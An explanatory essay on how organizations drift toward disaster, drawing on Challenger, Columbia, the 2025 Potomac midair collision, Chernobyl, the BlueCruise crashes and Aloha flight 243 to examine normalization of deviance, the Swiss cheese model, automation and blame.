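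Her explanation works better for the years before the teleconference than for the teleconference. The engineers had come to accept some erosion, but they clearly objected to launching in that cold. Thiokol's managers changed their advice after an important customer complained about it, and the remark about hats implies that they knew an engineer and a manager might answer differently. Their decision fell somewhere between a gamble and an honest misreading of the data. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who had argued against launching, did not think his employer or NASA had learned enough from the accident. He wrote in *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk* that "inadequate rethinking of risk" had followed it.

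Vaughan also describes "structural secrecy", in which the division of labour keeps information from the people who need it, even when no one is hiding it. The senior NASA officials who gave the final approval to launch did not know that Thiokol's engineers had objected the night before. The managers on the call considered the matter settled at their own level, as the rules allowed. A rule requiring managers to report objections along with their decision might correct this, whereas dismissing a dishonest manager would not.

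### Columbia

NASA lost a second shuttle in much the same way. On 1 February 2003, *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven crew members. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing, and hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry. NASA's original requirements did not allow foam to hit the shuttle at all, but after two decades of such strikes, managers had come to regard the damage as something to repair before the next flight.

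While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing to find out whether the damage was serious. Managers did not pursue the request, partly because nobody had shown that it was. As in 1986, the people who were worried had to prove there was a danger.

The board that investigated the *Columbia* accident drew on Vaughan's work and concluded that NASA had not corrected the organizational causes of the *Challenger* disaster. *Columbia* is stronger evidence for her theory than *Challenger*, because she published the theory seven years before the accident and could not have fitted it to the facts of that case. But it is still only one case, and it comes from the same agency. A full account of how NASA's managers handled risk would also have to explain the 87 flights completed between the two losses.

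### Drift

In 1997 the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen offered a general explanation of why capable people in different industries keep moving towards danger. He pictured all the possible ways of doing a job as an area with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organization goes bankrupt, and beyond the second, the workload becomes intolerable. The third is the limit of safe performance. Managers look for savings, which moves the work away from bankruptcy, and workers look for easier methods, which moves it away from an intolerable workload. Both kinds of change tend to push the work towards the limit of safe performance.

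The boundaries also differ in how clearly people can see them. Accountants see losses every month and workers notice fatigue the same day, but most shortcuts have no visible effect on safety. Suppose one maintenance crew must make ten checks on a pump and a second crew must repeat them. If the first crew drops one check, the second will usually catch any fault, so nothing happens. If the second crew drops the same check a year later, nothing happens until that part fails. Each crew's shortcut would have been fairly safe if the other had followed the instructions. Rasmussen traced the pressures behind such shortcuts up through management and regulators to government, and control theorists later developed this idea.

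On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard, after the fighter pilots mistook them for Iraqi helicopters. The Black Hawks were on a different radio frequency from the fighters and were transmitting the wrong identification code for the area, and American controllers in a radar aircraft did not intervene. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, a former American army officer, explains that each of the groups involved had gradually adapted the official procedures to suit its own work. This caused little trouble while the groups rarely interacted, but when they did, each assumed that the others were still following the official procedures.

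Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who wrote *Drift into Failure* (2011), emphasizes time and competition. As Barkett and colleagues summarize him, organizations under sustained pressure move towards the limits of safe operation in small steps, and each step makes the next easier to justify. No single step needs to be reckless. Drift is therefore hard to stop, because anyone who objects to the latest change is objecting to something only slightly different from what the organization already accepts.

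"Drift" is a slightly misleading word, though, because it implies that the direction is known. Some departures from written instructions make the work safer. People can recognize a new method as drift only if they know where the boundary of safe performance is, and Rasmussen argued that they usually don't. Researchers who apply the term after a crash have the benefit of hindsight, since the boundary has already been crossed.

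### The collision over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, an army Black Hawk collided with an American Airlines regional jet about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. It was the deadliest American aviation accident since 2001, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was flying down the Potomac River on Route 4, which passed under the approach to runway 33, one of the airport's shorter runways. The jet had been heading for the main runway until the controller asked its crew to use runway 33 instead.

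*On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) presents to Congress the analysis by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which Homendy chairs. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew that a jet to the south was circling to runway 33. The crew did not hear the word "circling" because of poor radio reception. They could see the lights of several airliners in the dark, and the instructor on board reported that he had the traffic in sight. He asked for visual separation, a procedure in which a pilot is responsible for keeping clear of an aircraft he can see. Twenty seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but somebody in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words "pass behind". The instructor again said he could see the jet.

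One controller was handling both the helicopters and the airliners that night, although the tower had enough staff to divide the work. About 90 seconds before the collision, he was responsible for 12 aircraft. Homendy says the controller had probably come to expect visual separation to work because it was used so often. Because the method had "repeatedly worked as expected", it became harder for a busy controller to notice when it was failing.

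There had been many close calls before the collision. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), covers 944,179 commercial operations at the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. On 15,214 occasions, an airliner and a helicopter came within one nautical mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically. On 85 of these, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

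Pilots had also reported the problem. In April 2024, one described an automatic alert about a helicopter some 300 feet below his aircraft, said controllers had not warned him, and asked for better separation between airliners and helicopters along the river. The NTSB found that air traffic staff had repeatedly raised concerns but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not acted on them.

The NTSB's list of probable causes is much longer than the verdicts Galison complained about. It begins with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, its failure to review the route, and the heavy reliance on visual separation to keep traffic moving. It also includes the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the airliner, the tower's workload, and the army's failure to tell its pilots how inaccurate their altimeters could be. In its summary, the NTSB describes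 a "gradual normalization" of visual separation as the main way of keeping helicopters and airliners apart.

The phrase "normalization of deviance" fits some of the evidence better than the rest. Controllers and managers knew how much they relied on visual separation and had come to accept it, much as NASA accepted eroded O-rings. But visual separation was an approved procedure, so using it did not break the rules. The FAA did deviate from the rules by not regularly carrying out the required yearly review of the helicopter routes.

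The helicopters' frequent flights above the height limit are closer to Turner's idea of a warning that nobody notices. The collision happened at about 278 feet, on a route with a limit of 200 feet. When the FAA later examined 523 helicopter flights on that stretch of Route 4, it found that 260 had exceeded the limit at some point. The army brigade had no system for detecting these breaches, and many of its pilots wrongly believed that keeping to the limit would separate them from the airliners. An inspection in November 2024 still rated the battalion's safety management 94 per cent compliant. The battalion safety officer estimated that he spent about three-quarters of his time on occupational safety, and his latest briefing to aircrew had covered topics like slips and falls in winter.

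The controllers who had raised concerns fit neither description. They had noticed the danger and had not become used to it, but they lacked the authority to move the route. Turner had allowed for this when he wrote that powerful groups can decide which hazards to recognize officially. Bloomberg (2026) quotes Homendy blaming "entire organizations" for failing to use data they had or follow repeated recommendations.

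The FAA removed that section of Route 4 from its charts within seven weeks of the accident, which the NTSB judged went further than its recommendation. The FAA has moved more slowly on the other recommendations. In *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, Shepardson (2026) reported for Reuters on 14 September that the NTSB had rejected the FAA's responses to 11 of 33 recommendations. The main dispute is over ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. According to Homendy, it could have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before it. The FAA had not agreed to require the equipment. Its administrator had said in July that the agency could act without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. The two chambers had passed rival bills.

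The FAA may have acted despite an "unacceptable" rating, which the NTSB also uses when the agency disagrees or proposes an alternative that the Board considers inadequate. In its letter, the FAA said it had finished reviewing helicopter routes in four of six cities and had issued a directive to keep helicopters and planes apart.

### The drift that nobody investigates

Turner, Vaughan and Snook all chose their cases because they had ended in disaster. Their studies can show how an organization came to accept a danger, but not how often organizations accept similar dangers without harm. Perrow had made the same criticism of accident investigations, which he called "left censored". Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own case studies.

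NASA's records suggest that the limit is serious. Eroded O-rings and falling foam destroyed two shuttles, but most of the other problems covered by the agency's thousands of waivers never destroyed one. An engineer who predicted in 1985 that every accepted anomaly would lead to disaster would have been wrong about nearly all of them except the O-rings.

Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found evidence of normalization of deviance in all five industries it covered, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. They take this to mean that the process is characteristic of organizations that manage risk under competitive pressure, regardless of industry. That may well be true, but it makes the process less useful for predicting accidents, because something that occurs in both airlines and hospitals cannot by itself explain why some organizations have more accidents than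 others.

Normalization of deviance is also easy to diagnose in hindsight. Barkett and colleagues interpret Three Mile Island as a case of it because operators had become used to dealing with small faults informally. Perrow blamed the accident on the plant's structure, and Hopkins blamed it on the plant's managers. These explanations are partly compatible, but almost any workplace has informal habits that an investigator could call normalized deviance after an accident. Researchers therefore need to say in advance which departures count as deviance.

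### Picking out the real warning

Even an organization that takes every anomaly seriously will have trouble finding the important one. Suppose engineers record 1,000 anomalies, only one of which would lead to a disaster, and have a good screening test that detects 90 per cent of true precursors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless anomalies. On average the test will flag 0.9 true precursors and about 50 harmless anomalies, so a flagged anomaly has slightly less than a 2 per cent chance of being a true precursor (0.9 ÷ 50.85). A manager who dismissed every alarm would nearly always be right, and would probably gain a reputation for good judgement. After the disaster, hindsight bias would make the one correct alarm look much clearer than it had been.

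This argument only partly excuses managers. The test still reduces 1,000 anomalies to about 51, and investigating 51 is a small burden compared with losing a shuttle. If a second, equally accurate test made its errors independently, an anomaly flagged by both would have about a 24 per cent chance of being a true precursor. However, requiring both flags would miss 19 per cent of true precursors, and it is hard to make the tests independent if the same people, with the same beliefs about the hazard, design both.

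The Washington records support both sides. Between 2013 and 2024, controllers filed 172,518 mandatory reports about the airport's airspace, and only 90 of them, or about 1 in 1,900, concerned close calls between helicopters and airliners. The airport even looked fairly safe by one measure. Cockpit systems gave pilots 13.9 collision-avoidance instructions per 10,000 flights there, compared with 21.7 nationally, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. The FAA's monitoring did not single it out.

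But the FAA was averaging over all traffic. When analysts looked specifically at helicopters and airliners, they found the 85 closest encounters in data that the agency already had. The controllers and pilots who complained had effectively told the agency where to look, so in this case, at least, the warning was not hard to find.

### What a fair test would need

To find out whether drift causes accidents, researchers would have to choose organizations before knowing which will have one. They would also need a measure of drift that does not depend on the outcome, such as the share of helicopter flights above the published limit or the number of required reviews that a regulator has skipped. They could then follow the organizations for some years and compare their accident rates, adjusting for traffic and the danger of the work. Organizations that drifted without harm, or corrected the drift,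 would count as much as those that had accidents.

Serious accidents are too rare for this comparison to work easily. Suppose researchers followed 50 airports where helicopters often flew too high and 50 where they did not. Suppose also that each airport in the first group had a collision once every 100 years on average, and each in the second once every 300 years. After ten years, the researchers would expect five collisions in the first group and between one and two in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide. They could count close encounters instead, which are more common, but they would first have to show that airports with more close encounters also have more collisions.

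A quicker method would be to match organizations that had disasters with similar ones that did not, remove every sign of the outcome from their records, and ask experts to rate how far each had drifted. The records would have to come from the same period and be equally detailed. Such records would be hard to get, because a disaster prompts an inquiry that collects thousands of documents, while an organization that has not had one seldom opens its files.

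## Human error and layers of defence

Turner thought the last mistake before a disaster mattered relatively little, but many accident statistics count almost nothing else. In 2015 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, attributed the "critical reason" for 94 per cent of the crashes in a national survey to drivers. The critical reason is often the last failure before the crash. If a tired lorry driver drifts out of lane, the figures record a driver's error, even if the employer's long hours caused the tiredness. NHTSA warned that it was not assigning fault, but people often quote the number as the share of crashes that were drivers' fault.

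Hollnagel (1983) raised a more basic objection, arguing that "error" describes how an action turned out rather than what caused it, because people generally use the word only after something has gone wrong. To explain an accident, an investigator still has to find out why the action seemed sensible, or why someone did it unintentionally.

### Slips, mistakes and violations

The British psychologist James Reason tried to make the term more useful in *Human Error* (1990). *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)* quotes his definition of error as "the failure of planned actions to achieve their desired goal". In a slip, the plan is sound but the person does something else, as when a sailor who knows an aircraft's weight sets the landing cable for a different weight. In a mistake, the person does what they intended but the plan is wrong,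 as when the operators at Three Mile Island cut back the cooling water. Reason treated violations separately, as deliberate departures from a rule, usually without any wish to do harm, such as skipping a check to save time.

Slips, mistakes and violations call for different remedies. More training does little to prevent slips, because experienced people make them during routine work that takes little thought. A better layout of the controls helps more. Better training or instruments can correct mistakes. After a violation, managers need to find out whether staff had enough time to do the job while following the rule.

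Reason also distinguished active failures from latent conditions. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone working directly with the system, and its effects usually follow quickly. Earlier design or management decisions create latent conditions, which are weaknesses that do harm only in combination with other events. In the collision over the Potomac, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet was active, while the helicopter route under the runway approach was a latent condition. Latent conditions don't always come from bad decisions, since any organization with a limited budget will protect some things less well than others.

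Reason contrasted the habit of blaming individuals, which he called the person approach, with a system approach. *It is time to talk about people* quotes his premise that "humans are fallible and errors are to be expected, even in the best organizations." According to the chiropractic guidelines, the person approach still dominates medicine, partly because blaming an individual is easier and more satisfying than taking on an institution.

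### The Swiss cheese model

Safety experts had described accidents as sequences long before Reason. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* describes Heinrich's model from the 1930s, which represents an accident as a row of five falling dominoes. The first domino is "social environment and ancestry", the second is the person's own fault, and the last is the injury.

Reason's model focuses on the defences instead. It represents each barrier between a hazard and its victims as a slice of Swiss cheese, with the barrier's weaknesses as holes. An accident happens when the holes in every slice line up. The picture became so popular that six speakers in a row once showed it at a conference, according to testimony quoted in Perneger's *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (2005).

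People who use the model do not always agree on what the holes are. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide (or Bias) the Understanding and Analysis of Risks* counts both active and latent failures as holes. In *It is time to talk about people*, the weaknesses in the barriers are latent errors, which help cause active failures. When Perneger showed health professionals the diagram without its labels, their interpretations of its parts varied considerably.

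### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a plant has four safeguards, and each fails to stop one hazard in ten. If they fail independently, all four will fail together for only one hazard in 10,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

If a single cause, such as a flood or a maintenance crew's misunderstanding, disables all four safeguards in 1 per cent of cases, the chance of total failure rises to about one in 100 (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001), roughly a hundred times higher. An engineer who tested each safeguard separately would hardly notice, because each would fail about 11 per cent of the time instead of 10.

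Adding a fifth safeguard that shares the same weakness barely helps. Over a million hazards, the four safeguards would fail together about 10,100 times and the five about 10,010 times. Halving the frequency of the shared cause would cut the number to about 5,100, even with only four safeguards. Once a defence has a few layers, engineers usually gain more by looking for common-cause failures than by adding layers. For example, they can use different types of equipment, put it in separate rooms and have different people maintain it.

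Bhopal shows how misleading it can be to assume that layers of defence fail independently. The plant's refrigeration, scrubber and flare were all out of use when the gas escaped. If each had been out of use a tenth of the time for unrelated reasons, all three would have been out together for about nine hours a year. But the plant was losing money and cutting costs, which gave the three outages a common cause.

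Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, criticize the Swiss cheese model for assuming that failures are random, when risk depends on how a system is organized. They also object to multiplying small probabilities of component failure, often supplied by the manufacturer, and treating the tiny result as a reason to stop worrying. These probabilities usually assume good maintenance, which organizations tend to undervalue.

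The criticism applies more to the diagram, and to Perneger's description of holes that open and close at random, than to Reason's theory, in which a latent condition can open holes in several slices at once. But a reader who sees only the diagram will probably conclude that accidents are bad luck and that another slice would help.

Reason himself later described the model as a way to explain accidents to people, not a detailed method for investigating them. He also worried that investigators were going too far back in search of organizational causes. Perrow's objection to accident investigations applies here too, since organizations without accidents also have latent conditions.

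### Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a power surge destroyed the fourth reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. Thirty-one plant staff and emergency workers died in the accident or soon afterwards. The staff had been testing whether a turbine slowing down during a power cut could supply electricity until the diesel generators started. They had planned to run the test at 700 megawatts of heat or more, but the power fell much too low. They withdrew most of the control rods to raise it, but could reach only 200 megawatts.

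In that state, boiling in the cooling water sped up the chain reaction, which then boiled more water. The test slowed some of the pumps, and boiling increased. When the operators ordered an emergency shutdown, the rods began moving back into the core, which would take 18 seconds. The rods had graphite sections below the part that absorbed neutrons. As the rods moved down, the graphite displaced water from the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the shutdown system at first strengthened the reaction there. Soviet experts calculated that the power reached 100 times its normal maximum within four seconds.

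That August, Soviet scientists presented their account in Vienna to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but did not mention the effect the graphite could have. An IAEA analyst had already told reporters that the accident "certainly was human error", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. The agency's expert advisers then wrote the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986) in about a week. They blamed "a remarkable range of human errors and violations of operating rules", combined with features of the reactor that made the effects worse. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the Soviet position was that only flagrant violations could have turned the design's drawbacks into a disaster.

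The same advisory group revised its findings in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7. Several of the supposed violations turned out not to be violations:

| Charge against the operators in 1986 | Finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| They ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which the rules forbade | No such rule existed, though it should have |
| They ran all eight main pumps | No document forbade this, but the flow in some pumps was too high |
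| They switched off the emergency cooling | The test plan required it and the chief engineer had approved it |
| They blocked the automatic shutdown for loss of both turbines | Normal procedures required this at low power |
| They disabled the shutdown linked to the steam drums' water level | They had not done so |
| They left too few control rods in the core | True, but the control room had no convenient display of the margin |

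The computer that calculated the rod margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. Most operators seem to have thought the margin mattered for balancing power across the core. They did not know that it also affected how strongly boiling would speed up the reaction.

Soviet engineers had discovered the problem with the graphite in 1983, at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other plants and said he would change the rods, but he did not, and no one imposed the planned limits on withdrawing the rods completely. The advisory group found it "reprehensible" that such a defect had been known for so long and left in place.

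INSAG-7 still faulted the operators for changing the test conditions on the spot, when they should have stopped, and then starting the test at far too low a power. The IAEA's summary of *The Chernobyl Accident* (1993) says the group stood by its general conclusions about the causes. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who had supervised the test, thought the revised report still contained errors. In another article in Nuclear Engineering International, he rejected the idea that a high flow of water had let boiling start at the bottom of the core, and said he had told the IAEA so in 1987.

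The control rods also show why the number of defences can be misleading. The group's 1986 report said that at least two barriers should remain after any component fails, but that a fast power surge can endanger all of them. At Chernobyl, the same rods adjusted the power, affected how the reactor responded to boiling, and shut it down in an emergency, so the operators weakened several protections at once when they withdrew nearly all of the rods.

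The advisers thought that a pump failure or a burst fuel channel could have caused almost the same accident, and asked whether it mattered which weakness was the actual cause. That supports Reason's emphasis on latent conditions. But reactors of this type had run for more than 100 reactor-years without such a disaster. The unusual test that night greatly increased the chance of an accident that the design had made possible.

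### Safety culture

The 1986 report introduced the phrase "nuclear safety culture", and the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) developed it. The term covers the attitudes and practices of individuals and organizations that give safety the attention it deserves, even when production suffers. The 1991 report traced safety culture to national law, which has to establish who is responsible for what. According to INSAG-7, the Soviet regulator was not independent and had approved a reactor design that broke many of the country's own requirements.

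The phrase "poor safety culture" explains little without these findings because, like "normalization of deviance", it fits almost any organization after an accident. It is more informative to say that the designers knew about the rods for three years and didn't change them.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automating work to reduce human error can make the remaining human work harder. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to operators. The operator's main job becomes watching a system that rarely needs help, which people do badly. Operators also lose skills they no longer practise, yet they have to take over when something unusual happens, which is when skill matters most. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because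 their operators get so little practice.

Two fatal crashes in 2024 involved Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise, which steers and controls the speed on certain motorways while the driver, hands off the wheel, is supposed to keep watching the road. On 24 February, one of the cars hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. On 3 March, another hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia, killing two people. In both crashes, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026).

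Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control deliberately ignored stationary vehicles, because it might otherwise mistake a sign or a bridge for a car and brake suddenly in traffic. Both cars were travelling at more than 70 mph. The owner's manual gave general warnings about the cruise control but did not mention this limit. The separate emergency braking system was unlikely to recognize a stopped car at that speed in the dark. The driver was therefore the main protection against hitting a stopped car, as Bainbridge would have expected.

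Another camera monitored the driver. It gave a warning when the driver had looked away from the road for five seconds, but a forward glance of 0.2 seconds restarted the count. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the road three times, for a total of one second, and otherwise looked at the central screen, apparently to follow directions to a charging station. The system classed him as attentive. It had warned him twice in the previous half-minute, during which he looked away for a total of 14 to 20 seconds.

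The NTSB cites decades of research showing that people are poor at monitoring automation, and several studies in which drivers did more things unrelated to driving while using such systems. It also found that both drivers were familiar with the technology. Longer experience may make drivers less careful, as they learn that the system usually works.

The crashes therefore support Bainbridge's argument about attention fairly well, but they don't test her argument about skill. The San Antonio driver failed to look, and nothing suggests he had lost the ability to steer. The Philadelphia crash is weaker evidence because the driver was drunk, was probably using a phone, and was doing about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, so she might well have crashed in an ordinary car. We also can't tell from two crashes whether BlueCruise makes driving more or less dangerous overall, and the NTSB considers the national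 database of such crashes incomplete.

Automation can also weaken the human layer of defence. Suppose a driver alone misses one dangerous obstacle in 100, and an automated system misses one in ten. If they fail independently, together they miss one in 1,000. But if relying on the system makes the driver miss one in ten, together they miss one in 100, which is no better than the driver alone.

Skores reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that Ford told CNN the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because the cruise control and the driver monitor both worked as Ford had designed them, and the NTSB thought the design was inadequate.

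### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails, which protects the system and its makers. The safety driver of the Uber test car involved in a fatal 2018 crash is a well-known example.

The Chernobyl operators partly fit the description. They had real control over the reactor, but nobody had told them that the shutdown system could increase the reactor's power. A Soviet court sentenced the plant's director, chief engineer and deputy chief engineer to ten years each, while the reactor's designers did not stand trial.

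The BlueCruise drivers are harder to classify, because either of them could have braked at any time. The San Antonio driver comes closer to Elish's idea, since supervising the car required a kind of attention that people find hard to sustain, and the monitoring system accepted his brief glances. The NTSB named his failure to respond as the probable cause and the car's limitations as a contributing factor, yet it directed all six of its new recommendations to Ford and the federal government. Its chair also criticized the industry's marketing, and showed a Ford commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat pretended to conduct an orchestra with her eyes closed. The Philadelphia driver chose to drink and speed, so calling her a crumple zone would excuse too much. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending in March 2026, according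 to the Associated Press.

Kroll and colleagues see a similar shift of responsibility in artificial intelligence. They say many safety methods leave front-line developers or customers to deal with the risks.

### Blame and just culture

The main reasons not to blame people for errors are practical. Punishment is a poor way to prevent slips, because people don't make them on purpose. Suppose a nurse gives ten times the right dose because the decimal point on a pump is hard to see. If the hospital sacks her, the next nurse will use the same pump and have a good reason to hide a near miss. Confidential reporting schemes depend on people believing they can safely admit errors.

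But some people knowingly take serious risks with other people's lives, and fear of punishment may stop them. People who are hurt can also reasonably expect someone to answer for what happened. A no-blame policy that covered everyone would protect the designer who left the flawed Chernobyl control rods unchanged, as well as the operators who did not know about the flaw.

Reason and others proposed a compromise called "just culture". Staff can report errors without fear of punishment, but everyone knows that some conduct remains unacceptable. In a common version, managers support a person who made a slip, find out why someone took a risky shortcut, and discipline someone who was reckless. To decide which response applies, they can ask whether another person with the same training would probably have done the same thing in that situation (the substitution test).

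The test works reasonably well for the BlueCruise crashes. Many drivers look away when a car steers itself, so punishing the San Antonio driver would do little to prevent the next crash. The Philadelphia driver fails the test because most drivers do not drive drunk at 27 mph over the limit, but Ford should still change a monitor that can classify looking at a phone as looking at the road.

The substitution test, which asks whether a comparable worker would have acted the same way, works less well where unsafe practices have become normal across an industry. The IAEA's advisers assumed that practices at Chernobyl were typical of Soviet plants, so another crew might well have run the same experiment in the same way. The substitution test would then excuse nearly everyone, including people who ought to have known better. The managers who apply it may also have set the schedule or written the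 rule that the worker broke, which gives them a reason to call the worker reckless. Someone outside the worker's chain of command should therefore decide whether the worker is to blame, and should examine the managers' conduct as well.

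## Accidents caused by gaps in engineering knowledge

In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, the sociologist of technology Downer (2010) argues that a more careful person could not have prevented some accidents, although people who blame someone for an accident usually assume otherwise. He defines an epistemic accident as one that happens because a technical belief turns out to be wrong, even though engineers had good reasons to hold it. His main example is an airliner that lost part of its roof.

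### Aloha Airlines flight 243

On 28 April 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands with 95 people aboard. As it levelled off at 24,000 feet, an 18-foot section of the upper fuselage tore away. The rush of air swept a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, to her death, and eight other people were seriously injured. The pilots managed to land on Maui.

An airliner's skin stretches slightly whenever the crew pressurize the cabin, and over thousands of flights this can crack the metal, a process engineers call fatigue. Boeing's engineers expected some cracks and designed the fuselage to survive them. Straps divided the skin into panels ten inches square. In theory, a crack that reached a strap would turn, and a small flap of skin would open and let the air out safely. The design allowed for a tear of up to 40 inches, a limit based on the damage a broken engine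 blade might do.

When engineers drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurized fuselage section, the skin flapped open as predicted. They also pressurized half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights they planned for a 737, without producing a major crack. The Aloha aircraft had made 89,680 flights. Boeing later tested an old fuselage, which also behaved as expected.

But the Aloha aircraft differed from the test fuselages in important ways. On early 737s, neighbouring sheets of skin overlapped by about three inches, and the designers relied on glue, rather than the rivets, to carry the load across the joint. The glue was hard to use because it collected moisture if it was too cold and set early if it was too warm, so some joints bonded poorly, according to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*. Salt water seeped into the gaps and corroded the metal. The load then shifted to the rivets,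 and tiny cracks started at many neighbouring rivet holes.

Engineers call this multiple site damage. A row of tiny cracks could join up almost at once, making a tear too long for the straps to stop. Engineers knew about this kind of damage but wrongly believed that no such crack could grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between two inspections. This mistake also led the planners of a special inspection programme for older 737s to leave out the thin fuselage skin, because they expected any serious crack to open a flap that nobody could miss.

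### The argument

Downer argues from this case that engineers cannot test a machine in every condition it will meet, so they have to judge which conditions matter. Boeing's engineers thought fatigue depended mainly on the number of pressurizations, so they tested well-glued metal in a dry building instead of 19-year-old metal in salt air. Such judgements rest on theories about how metal behaves, and those theories rest on earlier tests, which required judgements of their own. Engineers can check any one judgement only by relying on others, so they can never verify all of them. He concludes that some will be wrong without anyone being able to tell, and that occasionally one of these will cause an accident that surprises competent people.

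In another paper, Downer describes a bacterium that seemed able to turn crop waste into useful products, so that less of it would be burned. Researchers in Oregon noticed that the leftover sludge still contained live bacteria, and added it to soil planted with wheat. The plants died within two weeks. The researchers found the problem by asking a new question, and running the earlier tests for longer might never have revealed it.

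Tests clearly depend on judgement, but a false belief causes an accident only if the error affects how the machine behaves. Newton's mechanics is strictly false, as Downer notes, yet the error would show up in very few technologies. Engineers also add safety margins, partly to cover problems they have not thought of. Downer's argument therefore makes it likely that some surprises will occur across many machines and many years, but, like Perrow's, it gives no way to estimate how many.

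### How these accidents differ from Perrow's

An epistemic accident can result from a single failure, whereas Perrow's system accidents require several failures to interact. In the Aloha accident, a single structure failed from a familiar cause, so it would count as a component failure accident in Perrow's scheme. Novelty, rather than complexity or tight coupling, makes epistemic accidents more likely. A panel made of a new composite material is simple in Perrow's sense, but nobody has seen how it behaves after thirty years of flying.

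Epistemic accidents also tend to recur, because every copy of the design depends on the same false belief. In 1954 two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up within four months, and investigators established only after the second breakup that stress was concentrating at the corners of the windows. Once engineers find the mistake, they can correct it everywhere. Downer thinks engineers learn much less from system accidents, because the same combination of small faults will probably never happen again.

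He overstates this difference. He writes that the failures at Three Mile Island might not recur in ten thousand years, but an earlier near miss at Davis-Besse had followed much the same sequence. The reactors' builder also changed its design after Three Mile Island.

Engineers did not eliminate the danger once they understood the Aloha accident. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the FAA has since discussed about a dozen other cases of widespread fatigue damage in airliners and issued about 100 orders to deal with the problem. In one of these cases, in 1998, maintenance staff took apart a joint on a Boeing 727 and found a hidden 20-inch crack. Finding such damage on the ground, before it causes an accident, is much of what learning from an earlier accident can achieve.

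### How long a test would have to run

Suppose a machine fails at random, at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). If a test of n hours produces no failures, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below the value that would produce such a clean test only 5 per cent of the time:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3/n

Showing that a machine fails less than once per billion hours would therefore take about three billion hours without a failure. That is roughly 340,000 years for one unit, or 340 years for a thousand units running at once. By the same rule, 150,000 pressurizations without a failure show only that a fuselage fails less than about once in 50,000 flights. Even this assumes that fatigue is random, but it gets worse with age. Boeing's confidence must have come mostly from its theory of how cracks grow.

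Systems that lives depend on often have reliability targets as strict as one failure in a billion hours. In a 1993 NASA study, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

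Fixing bugs as they appear does not shorten the wait enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years.

Engineers might instead have three teams write the program separately and let the computer use the majority answer. If each version gives a wrong answer once in a million runs, and the versions fail independently, two or more will be wrong together about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.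 To show that shared errors were rare enough, engineers would have to run the same impossibly long test they had hoped to avoid.

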